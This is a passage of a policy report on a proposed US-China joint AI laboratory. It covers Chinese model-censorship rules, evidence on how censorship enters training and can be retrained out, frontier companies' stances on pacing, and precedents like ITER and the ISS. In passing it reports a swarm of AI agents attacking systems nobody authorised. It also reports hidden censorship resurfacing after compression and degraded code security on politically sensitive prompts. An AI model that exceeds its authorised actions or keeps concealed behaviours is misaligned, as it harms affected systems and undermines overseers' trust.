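| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 by hand and 1,000 by software, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

A model could meet the 90% requirement while failing every question on the four most political of the 31 risks, which are subversion, harm to the national image, separatism and "false and harmful information". Each risk needs at least 50 questions, so these four could make up only 200 of the 2,000. The refusal test is harder to pass this way. The same four risks need at least 20 questions each in a bank of 500, so a model that answered all of them would refuse at most 84%. A model also can't pass by avoiding politics altogether,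 because the questions it has to answer include some about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs.

A company can't meet the standard just by adding a filter to an American model. The standard deals with filters separately and defines model-generated content as the model's output before any other software processes it. The Chinese version would therefore need its own political training.

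The rules on training data affect the shared base more directly. Companies must filter all of this data, including the text used in the earliest stage of training, and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". They must also combine foreign material "reasonably" with Chinese material. A source can be a whole website, so a huge reference site with a few forbidden pages might be accepted, while a foreign newspaper's China coverage would not. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete fiercely.

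### The Party's deeper worry

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six risks of AI in his September 13, 2026 essay warning of American cyber weapons. The first was that AI was "directly threatening our political security, institutional security, and ideological security", as quoted in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). Chen wrote that hostile forces could use it to produce fake videos and political rumours cheaply and in bulk. More than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June, and according to the Chinese text, their daily use was over 140 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that models process.

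The other risks Chen named were cyberattacks, spying and leaks, foreign technology monopolies, disruption of social governance and changes in warfare. On leaks, he complained that Chinese users were entering sensitive information into foreign AI products. China would therefore want to run its own copy of a shared model at home. He also called for stronger security reviews and a platform to monitor AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

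*La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026), a French commentary on the essay, concludes that the Party worries above all about its grip on politics. Other official texts support that reading:

- The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, puts cybersecurity work under Party leadership in its third article.
- Draft rules on internet services, published for comment in July 2026, would require providers and regulators alike to uphold Party leadership. People who work in these services would need a "correct political direction", and a new section covers AI.
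- Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that China should mobilise resources nationwide and rely on itself in AI, as reported in Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025).

Chen also quotes Xi's instruction to "firmly retain the initiative" in developing and governing AI (translated by David Cowhig, 2026). A half share in a joint laboratory could satisfy that instruction if Beijing saw it as a way to gain influence over American AI, but a half share is hard to reconcile with self-reliance.

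Separate Chinese and American versions would address concerns about what Chinese users read, but not Chen's first fear, because a hostile group could still use the American version to write rumours about Xi. Beijing might then ask for limits on the American version too, which no US president could easily grant. But its case would be weak, since American companies already sell models that can write such rumours and a joint laboratory would add little to the danger.

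### Where a model gets its politics

A model picks up facts and attitudes at several stages, and the two countries could separate some of them more easily than others.

| Stage | What it adds | Would a joint team have to agree on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on a vast collection of text | Facts, languages and associations between ideas | Yes, on which text to use |
| Further training in skills | Ability at coding, mathematics and long tasks | Yes, if both versions are to be equally capable |
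| Further training in how to answer | Refusals, tone and opinions | No |
| Filters at the point of use | Blocks on particular questions and answers | No |

Pretraining matters because censorship changes the text a model learns from. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts trained simple language models on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, and on the Chinese-language Wikipedia. The Baidu Baike model associated "democracy" with words such as "chaos", while the Wikipedia model associated it with words such as "stability". Hannah Waight, Roberts and colleagues have found that commercial chatbots, including American developers' models, describe China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English, probably because Chinese state media makes up so much of the Chinese text online.

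Later training seems to explain more of the outright censorship. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) put 145 political questions to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused under 3%. The Chinese models also censored more than the American ones in English, where their training text should have been much more varied. Pan and Xu take this as a sign that developers' deliberate changes matter more than the data.

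The US government's CAISI got a similar result in September 2025, when it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Party narratives. CAISI ran them from downloaded weights on its own servers, so filters on DeepSeek's website could not have caused the difference. The test was not neutral, because the White House had instructed CAISI in its AI plan two months earlier to check Chinese models for Party talking points. But Pan and Xu found the same pattern with different questions.

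### Training the censorship out

If censorship comes mostly from the later stages of training, more training should remove it. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model on about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 topics that the Party censors. The new version answered nearly all of more than 1,000 test questions, and its scores in mathematics and reasoning hardly changed. Microsoft did much the same two months later, and its version answered 99.3% of prompts on blocked topics, more than twice as many as the original.

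Both projects were tiny compared with training R1, and they are good evidence that one base model can support two versions with different politics. A joint laboratory would have an easier task, because both projects started with a model that already had Chinese political training, while the laboratory could separate the versions before adding any.

Another result would make American security agencies uneasy. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Can Rager and David Bau found that Perplexity's model resisted censorship in its normal form, but a copy compressed to run on less hardware gave Party-approved refusals again. The retraining had hidden some of the old behaviour without erasing it.

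In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that political training may also affect non-political work. DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time when the prompt contained no sensitive terms, but 27% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not think DeepSeek had planned this, and suggested that the model had learned to associate such terms with something bad. A joint team would have good reason to keep all political training out of the shared base, even if neither side intended sabotage.

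### What Washington would demand

American leaders would insist that a shared model be free of Party censorship. In July 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. A president who had signed both that order and the American AI plan could hardly let federal agencies use a model that refused to discuss Tiananmen Square, though neither document deals with a joint laboratory.

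No single finished model could meet both governments' conditions, because Chinese rules require it to refuse some questions that Washington would require it to answer. If each country had its own version, most of the remaining conflict would be over the pretraining text. The two teams could train a shared base model only on text that both accepted, and the American team could then train its version on the text that the Chinese rules had excluded.

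One experiment suggests that leaving material out of the training data need not weaken the base model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons before training models with 6.9 billion weights, and the models did no worse on unrelated tasks. The knowledge was hard to restore, even with further training on 300 million tokens of such text. A frontier laboratory could use far more text than that. But politics and history appear in much more of the world's writing than virology does, so material about them would be harder to remove cleanly.

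The Chinese version would also cause trouble in Washington. In 2018 journalists revealed that Google was building Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Hundreds of Google employees protested, Vice President Mike Pence demanded that the company stop, and in 2019 Google told the Senate it had ended the project. OpenSeek would make the American government itself half-owner of a censored product. American engineers could leave the Chinese tuning to their Chinese colleagues, but the United States would still share in the profits.

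### Where the rules bend

In practice, China has tolerated a good deal of foreign AI with a Chinese layer on top. Bloomberg reported in February 2025 that Apple planned to use its own models on iPhones in China, with software from Alibaba to censor their answers. Under the current standard, models that run on a device must similarly check their answers against keyword lists and update those lists regularly. Samsung and Tesla took the simpler course of putting Chinese models in the phones and cars they sell there.

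The rules on using other developers' models have also loosened. Under a February 2024 technical document, companies were supposed to build public services only on base models that were already registered. The standard that replaced it has no such clause.

Even the rules on training data may matter less than their wording suggests. If the American accusations of distillation are right, several of the best-known Chinese models learned a great deal from Claude and other American systems, yet Chinese regulators still allowed their developers to offer them to the public. The regulators evidently care more about a model's output than about the source of its training data.

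The 2023 measures also exempt research and internal use. A joint laboratory could therefore train its base model, and Chinese ministries, factories and armed forces could use it, without offering anything to the public. In 2024, researchers at institutes linked to the Chinese military described adapting Meta's Llama model for intelligence work. Goldstein and Salib's plan depends on military uses like this one.

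The Party could rewrite any of these rules for a project it wanted. China has no general AI law yet, though one appears in the legislative plans for 2025 and 2026, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. The Party might hesitate more over doctrine. In an essay translated by Cowhig, the senior Marxist philosopher Wang Weiguang argues that particular social systems necessarily influence how people invent and use AI. An official who believed that would be suspicious of any base model that Americans had helped to train.

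### Control over people and technology

A shared base would need Chinese researchers to work with American ones, and Beijing has been making that harder. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that the travelers might reveal secrets or that Washington might detain them for leverage. The Information reported the next month that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports.

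Moving a company abroad does not necessarily free its founders from the Chinese government's control. Manus, an AI agent company founded by Chinese engineers, moved to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that China had barred two of its founders from leaving the country while officials reviewed the sale. In April the government ordered the companies to undo the sale.

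The commerce ministry went further on October 16, 2026, proposing export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict companies from deploying the listed models abroad but let foreigners keep using Chinese models through websites and apps. The draft would also exempt technology that developers have already made public and simplify licences for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

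If the joint laboratory's data centres stood outside China, its Chinese members would probably need licences to share their best unpublished models and methods, as would its American members. The Chinese licences would be much easier to get once Xi had approved the project, because the ministry that issues them answers to the Party. Until now Washington has had most of the technology controls to offer in a bargain, but under the draft China could soon offer to relax some of its own.

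## Where the frontier AI companies stand

Private companies own most of the technology that the US and Chinese governments would have to license to a joint laboratory. Several of these companies have asked for international rules on AI, which requires them to give up fairly little. They would have to give up more to support a joint project, and the most to hand over their own models and staff.

| Developer | International rules | A joint project | Giving up its own work |
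|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In favour | Suggested one as an option in 2023 | Promised in 2018 to help a safe project that got ahead, but left this out of its 2026 principles |
| Anthropic | In favour, with tighter chip controls on China | No public proposal | No promise |
| Google DeepMind | In favour | Its chief executive would like one | No promise |
| xAI | Elon Musk favours mutual testing | No public proposal | No promise |
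| Meta and Microsoft | Some voluntary commitments | No public proposal | No promise |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai | Some voluntary commitments | No public proposal | No promise |

### OpenAI

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety. It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

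OpenAI's promise would do little for a joint laboratory. It would not apply when the laboratory most needed OpenAI, because a new laboratory would not be close to AGI until leading developers had joined it. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether a project half-owned by China shared its values.

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders came closer to proposing a joint project. They wrote that major governments could set up a project "that many current efforts become part of", or that developers could agree to limit how much AI improved each year. An agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency would inspect the most advanced work. They did not name the governments or say whether OpenAI would give up its independence.

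The joint project does not appear in OpenAI's main plans from 2026. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) left out the charter's promise to help a rival, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. OpenAI had not formally withdrawn the promise, since the charter was still on its website in June. But Altman now expects only "periods" of collaboration with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems, after which OpenAI would continue its own work.

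That June, *Built for broad benefit*, by OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown. It also opposed concentrating power among a few companies, governments or individuals, which gives OpenAI a principled as well as a commercial reason to oppose a laboratory with a monopoly. The company's detailed requests that month were for American law. *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (OpenAI, 2026) asked for a national framework and a stronger CAISI.

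Altman was more specific about China in September. He thought Trump and Xi could fit an agreement on one page, according to *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize* (Ma, 2026). It would set rules for development, testing and monitoring. The two countries or an international body would check that both followed them and that neither was "running away" with the technology.

These terms go well beyond the official dialogue. To stop either country from pulling far ahead, the overseers would need to know how capable each country's best secret model was, which is also the hardest thing to verify under Goldstein and Salib's plan. But American and Chinese developers would stay separate, and OpenAI would keep its business.

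On November 30, Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise as safety methods improved, and developers would have to show that their safeguards worked before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*), and they want every frontier laboratory to make the same commitment. Companies would promise to hold back under certain conditions, but each would remain in charge of its own models.

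### Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has long argued for keeping AI from China. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead by scaling up AI quickly and denying its rivals chips, then share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its aims. He told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that export controls did not conflict with his fear of a race, because he was worried about the United States and China being equally matched, which is the balance Goldstein and Salib's plan aims for.

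In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic argued that safety talks with China were most likely to succeed if the United States tightened its controls and kept its lead in compute. But China habitually puts off negotiations in fields where it is behind, which counts against this argument.

Four months later, Amodei called for a slowdown. He wrote that AI had been improving much faster since the summer, because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps:

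1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and that developers could gain this time without giving up their commercial advantage or the American lead. His plan therefore asks China to slow down while it is behind. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restated the plan's last step as cooperation with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Amodei called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thought authoritarian states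 must not build AI first.

Anthropic's conduct fits this position. Since September 2025 it has refused to sell access to Claude to companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they are based, so it is unlikely to volunteer to partner with Chinese firms.

Amodei did accept some delay. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference roughly measures the extra delay that Anthropic will accept only if its rivals have to accept it too.

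Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, objects that making superintelligence safe would require many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause as soon as possible to show Beijing it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If Lifland is right about the time needed, Amodei can't get enough through a slowdown by companies in democratic countries alone.

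### How to measure a limit

OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to discuss what a limit would measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, with lower scores meaning better predictions. Each developer would promise not to go below a certain perplexity until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as accepting that publishing them would help competitors.

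Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 with the company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He said he was eager to work on shared measures but pointed out weaknesses in perplexity. It does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code by trial and error. Developers could also manipulate the measure, and a limit on it would push them to do more reinforcement learning instead.

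In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that general ability among open models with the same perplexity still rose about half as fast as at the open frontier. If closed models behave similarly, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

Limits based on compute can miss many of a frontier company's models. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the level above which the withdrawn AI Diffusion Framework would have controlled a closed model's weights.

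A perplexity limit would also be easier to check in China than in the United States. Many Chinese base models have public weights, so anyone can test them. For closed American models, Beijing would have to trust the company's figures or get inspectors into the company, so the same rule would require American developers to disclose more than their Chinese competitors.

### Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Microsoft

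Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has supported a joint project more clearly than any other head of a leading laboratory. In October 2023 he told the Guardian that he would eventually like a CERN for AI safety, which would do research but not necessarily build frontier models. In early 2025 he went further and called for a CERN for AGI, along with an inspection agency and a body like the UN to decide how to use the technology. At Davos in January 2026 he said he would support a pause if every other company and country agreed to one.

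Researchers at his company had studied the same ideas with outside academics in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). The paper considered an international partnership to develop advanced AI and share access to it, and a separate project for safety research. It warned that a safety project might draw researchers away from the leading developers, and that companies might refuse the project access to their models.

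Hassabis has not said that Google would hand over its models to a joint project, and he could not promise that himself. DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind had negotiated for years to gain more independence but had failed.

Musk, who controls xAI through SpaceX, supports less integration. His proposal for mutual testing would show each company what its competitors were about to sell, which would help those that were behind. His record is also a reason for caution about such proposals. In March 2023, the month he incorporated xAI, he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

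Microsoft and Meta have been less vocal about international limits. Both signed voluntary commitments at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, promising not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a level they had set in advance. But The Next Web reported that neither Microsoft nor Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, signed the accord on superintelligence that other AI executives agreed with Trump in September 2026. Meta also refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI in 2025. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, helped write the proposal for mutual sabotage.

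When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft received about 27% of the company and rights to use its models until 2032. OpenAI would therefore need Microsoft's agreement to give a joint laboratory exclusive control of those models.

### The Chinese developers

The leading Chinese companies have made some safety promises but have not publicly offered to merge their work with that of American rivals. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the Seoul commitments but missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing its risk limits. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic commitments on testing and security.

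Chinese companies' stated ambitions resemble those of the American companies. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that the company was aiming for superintelligence and that AGI was only a starting point. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that he wants to build AGI and keep publishing the company's models. Publishing weights already gives competitors part of what a joint laboratory would share, but DeepSeek keeps its staff and unpublished experiments, and it still decides what to build next.

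Chinese companies may also say less about international policy because the government sets it, so their silence is weak evidence of what their founders want. It is stronger evidence that the US government would have to approach the Chinese government first.

### Rules that bind rivals

Anthropic has a lot to lose from a joint laboratory. It went public on November 19, 2026, and *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026) put its value at roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading. Investors paid for a share of the profits from models that Anthropic controls. If a joint laboratory owned the best model and licensed it to everyone, much of that value would disappear.

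Limits on everyone's development threaten the companies much less. A company that slows down alone can lose customers and researchers to its rivals, but if all of them slow down together, the leading company stays ahead. It also spends less on its next model while still selling the current one. Common limits could therefore benefit Anthropic and OpenAI commercially, even if their executives sincerely fear AI.

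Karpf (2026) made this charge in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* after Amodei's September essay, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. In a newsletter post the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf also rejected Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who have the power of the state behind them.

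Amodei answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. He has also asked Congress for rules that would bind Anthropic, including embedded evaluators, which partly addresses Karpf's point about enforcement. OpenAI answers the charge of shutting out competitors by saying that weaker models should be exempt. It has also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, and *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company believes the pause hurts it competitively.

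These sacrifices are real but small. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its delay. The price may have risen for other reasons, but investors evidently did not regard the six-week delay as a disaster. Nobody has tested how they would react if Anthropic lost its independence.

The companies' self-interest helps explain why they propose limits so much more often than joint ownership, though it doesn't show that they are wrong about the danger. Chipmakers have different interests. Parekh describes Amodei and Nvidia's Jensen Huang as on opposite sides over China all year. A joint project that split compute equally would need many more advanced chips in China, so Nvidia could be one of the few large American companies to gain from it.

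### Could the companies block a deal?

The companies could not set up a joint project on their own. Stan (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start* that Altman told Vanity Fair the companies would need exemptions from competition law even to discuss slowing down together. Altman also said that Trump's accord with the industry in some sense "has no real power", though he expected it to create some social pressure.

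The frontier AI companies have much more power to obstruct a joint laboratory than to create one. They could challenge a forced transfer in court, where the government would have to pay owners for any property it took. They could also lobby Congress. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz have been among the main funders of Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI regulation and launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a rival group that supports more safeguards. Both groups were set up to fight over domestic rules, but donors could use the same money to oppose a joint laboratory.

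Ordinary shareholders would have less influence over whether these companies joined a joint project than the companies' size suggests. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) explains that a trust elects most of Anthropic's board, while the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Zuckerberg controls Meta, and Page and Brin control Alphabet. A president who wanted these companies to join would need to persuade a few dozen people at most. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may also weigh its mission against profit, which would help them defend a decision to join in court.

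The staff might be harder to win over. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. A government that obtained a company's weights could still lose the people who knew how to build the next model. Some researchers might welcome a project that put safety first, but others would refuse to help the Chinese or American armed forces.

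### What governments can make companies do

The US government can quickly force a developer to withdraw its models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A June executive order had said that government testing of new models was voluntary and that it created no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

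Export controls are a powerful tool because frontier developers have customers and employees from all over the world. A company ordered not to let foreigners use a model could hardly run a global business with it. The threat of such an order might be enough to make a developer accept limits agreed with China.

Anthropic has also resisted the government with some success. In February 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measure.

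Withdrawing a model also takes much less cooperation than building one. The Commerce Department could keep a model off the market without help from Anthropic's researchers, but a joint laboratory would need them to explain their methods to foreign colleagues and keep inventing new ones. The events of June are therefore good evidence that Washington could enforce a limit, but much weaker evidence that it could force companies to pool their work.

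The Chinese government has even more power over its companies, and they have less chance of stopping it in court. In November 2020 regulators halted the payments company Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the largest in history at the time, two days before trading was due to begin. Five months later regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market position. In July 2021 they ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi, days after it had sold shares in New York against their wishes. Didi left the New York exchange the next year.

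Beijing can also influence which chips companies use. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that regulators had told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, so that they would use domestic ones. Xi could probably order DeepSeek or Alibaba to take part in a joint laboratory and expect them to comply formally. But he would still depend on their researchers to share their best ideas, and American partners would find it hard to tell whether the government had told the researchers to hold some back.

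## What rival states have pooled before

Rivals have shared big scientific projects, but Belfield and other sceptics reject these as models for AI because they have little direct military use. This objection implies that rivals pool only what matters little for power.

Anyone can protect this rule by deciding afterwards that whatever rivals pooled can't have mattered. It is fairer to say in advance what would refute it. A counter-example would have to meet four conditions:

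- Each state saw the other as a likely enemy when they signed.
- They developed or produced something under joint control, instead of just trading it or inspecting it.
- Both governments believed at the time that it would strongly affect military or economic power.
- Neither had recently collapsed or lost a war, so both could realistically have refused.

### Apollo and Soyuz

The Soviet Union turned down most early American offers to cooperate in space. *History of U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space*, published in 1985 by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, recounts that the Kennedy administration hoped for projects as large as a joint Moon landing. Soviet officials wanted to settle disarmament first, and they kept their space work secret because their civilian and military programmes were hard to separate. The two countries did agree in 1962 to exchange weather satellite data, but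 the Soviet data arrived late and were poorer than the Americans had expected.

In May 1970 Moscow accepted an American proposal for a common docking system, so each country could rescue the other's crews. President Nixon and Premier Kosygin signed an agreement in 1972, and on July 17, 1975, an Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soviet Soyuz. For two days the crews visited each other and carried out five joint experiments. NASA spent $214 million on the project, not counting a leftover spacecraft and rocket valued at $100 million. The Soviet Union did not publish its costs.

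Both governments wanted a symbol of better relations. NASA also wanted to keep its flight teams busy until the Space Shuttle was ready, and the Soviet programme may have wanted help after several failed dockings.

The two sides shared the specifications for the docking system, and each built its own half. They kept their rockets and manufacturing methods to themselves. Critics in Washington still complained that the United States was giving away technology. In *The Partnership* (Ezell and Ezell, 1978), NASA's official history, several of the Americans involved dismiss the complaint because the Apollo equipment was already out of date. For instance, NASA lent the Soviet team an Apollo radio of a model it was about to replace. Thomas Stafford, who commanded the American crew, thought "the only thing they could have learned from us was management". They were defending their own project, but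 the United States never did fly an Apollo spacecraft again.

The cooperation did not last long once relations worsened. In 1977 the two countries renewed their agreement for five years and began studying a flight to dock an American Shuttle with a Soviet space station, perhaps in 1981. By 1978 the White House had doubts, amid a quarrel over human rights, and it gradually dropped the idea. In 1982 it let the agreement lapse as part of its sanctions over martial law in Poland. The United States lost little by this, because it did not depend on Soviet equipment. Some smaller projects survived, and that same year a joint satellite system for finding ships and aircraft in distress began operating.

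### ITER

ITER, the fusion reactor in France, grew out of the November 1985 Geneva summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. Governments kept their research on it secret until 1958, by which time it was clear that fusion power plants were a long way off. ITER confines hot gas with magnets, a method with little use in weapons.

The United States left the ITER fusion project in the late 1990s over its cost and returned in 2003, the year China joined. The European Union, the United States, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and India signed the founding treaty in 2006. According to ITER (2026), Europe pays almost half the construction costs as the host, and the other six split the rest equally, or about 9% each.

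Members mostly contribute finished parts rather than cash. All may use the project's results, but they keep their own factories and production methods. Countries that study fusion with lasers, which helps them maintain nuclear weapons without testing them, do so in national laboratories.

Sharing the work this way is slow and expensive. Every member wanted its own industry to learn, so factories in different countries make the same kinds of parts. In 2006 the members expected construction to cost about €5 billion. By October 2025 the estimate for Europe's contribution alone had reached €25.8 billion, according to *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* (Feore, 2026), though inflation explains some of the increase. Nuclear Engineering International's *ITER remains on track* reported that, under the 2010 schedule, ITER would start running on its full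 fuel, a mixture of two forms of hydrogen, in March 2027. That start is now planned for 2039. Work has gone better recently. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that engineers installed the sixth of the reactor vessel's nine sections almost six months early.

Russia has stayed in ITER throughout its war in Ukraine. According to Euronews, sanctions on Russian ships delayed a 200-tonne Russian magnet by about six months in 2022, but it arrived, and a senior scientist told AFP that the reactor would not work without it. The project is technically exempt from the sanctions, and its rules provide no way to expel a member, according to Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*. On December 2, 2026, the Russian business news agency Prime carried a RIA Novosti report that Russians would take several posts in ITER's management. CERN's council, by contrast,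 was able to suspend Russia's observer status in March 2022, as Chatham House notes.

European governments are therefore still building a reactor with a company that supplies the Russian army, which they are trying to weaken. Rosatom, the Russian state company that oversaw work on the magnet, also helps run Russia's nuclear weapons complex and makes conventional weapons used in Ukraine, according to RUSI's *Rosatom is a Military Supplier*.

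ITER is some evidence against the sceptics' rule, because fusion may yet become very valuable. In Xinhua's *La Chine s'impose comme l'un des leaders mondiaux de la fusion* (2026), ITER's deputy head, Alain Bécoulet, recalls that China began with tiny laboratories and little know-how and is now a world leader in fusion. He may have been generous, since he was speaking to Chinese state media about a partner he depends on, and China's heavy investment at home may explain some of its progress. Still, ITER probably helped China, a rival of the United States, catch up.

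But the members agreed to share when commercial fusion was decades away. Now that it looks closer, several of them are putting more effort into their national programmes, and the European Commission published a plan in December 2026 to turn publicly funded research into an industrial advantage. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes the EU's growing unease about relying on Russian expertise in a field it now considers strategic. A joint AI laboratory's product would be valuable from the first day, so its members would not have an early period in which sharing was easier.

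### The International Space Station

In the 1980s, the United States planned a space station with Europe, Japan and Canada, partly to compete with the Soviet Union. After the Soviet collapse, Russia had long experience of running stations but almost no money. The American and Russian governments agreed in September 1993 to combine their plans. *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space* (1995), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, attributes such projects to the broad improvement in political relations and describes them as unimaginable only a few years earlier.

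Washington also had a security motive. It feared that unpaid Russian rocket engineers would sell their skills. In late 1992, Russian officials stopped dozens of missile specialists at a Moscow airport on their way to North Korea. NASA agreed to pay Russia $400 million for flights to its Mir station and early work on the new station. Russia promised to respect international limits on missile exports and not to give India the technology for making advanced rocket engines.

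NASA's payments to Russia did not end concern that Russian space organisations were helping Iran's missile programme. In 2000 Congress restricted the payments unless the president could confirm that no such help was being given. It relaxed the rule in 2005 because the Shuttle was due to retire and NASA would soon depend on Russian spacecraft to reach the International Space Station.

Russia built the first module of the International Space Station, which launched in 1998, and the United States paid for it. NASA's inspector general counted almost $75 billion of American spending on the station by 2013, including Shuttle flights. The partners exchange the data they need to connect and operate their modules safely, but each keeps legal control of its own modules and can withhold technology that its export laws protect.

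The International Space Station survived bad relations much better than Apollo-Soyuz did. In 2014 NASA cut most contacts with the Russian government over the annexation of Crimea but exempted the station. In 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia's space chief said his country would leave after 2024, but the next year Russia agreed to stay until 2028. The Russian modules contain the main engines that keep the station in orbit and get much of their electricity from the American side, so neither country could easily run its half alone. From 2011 to 2020 NASA also depended on Russian capsules to carry its astronauts.

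The International Space Station is a weak precedent for a bargain with China today. Russia joined when it was poor and Washington hoped it would become a friend. China was neither poor nor a country Washington hoped to befriend, and it never became a partner. Congress passed the Wolf Amendment, which barred NASA from working with China, and China built its own station instead.

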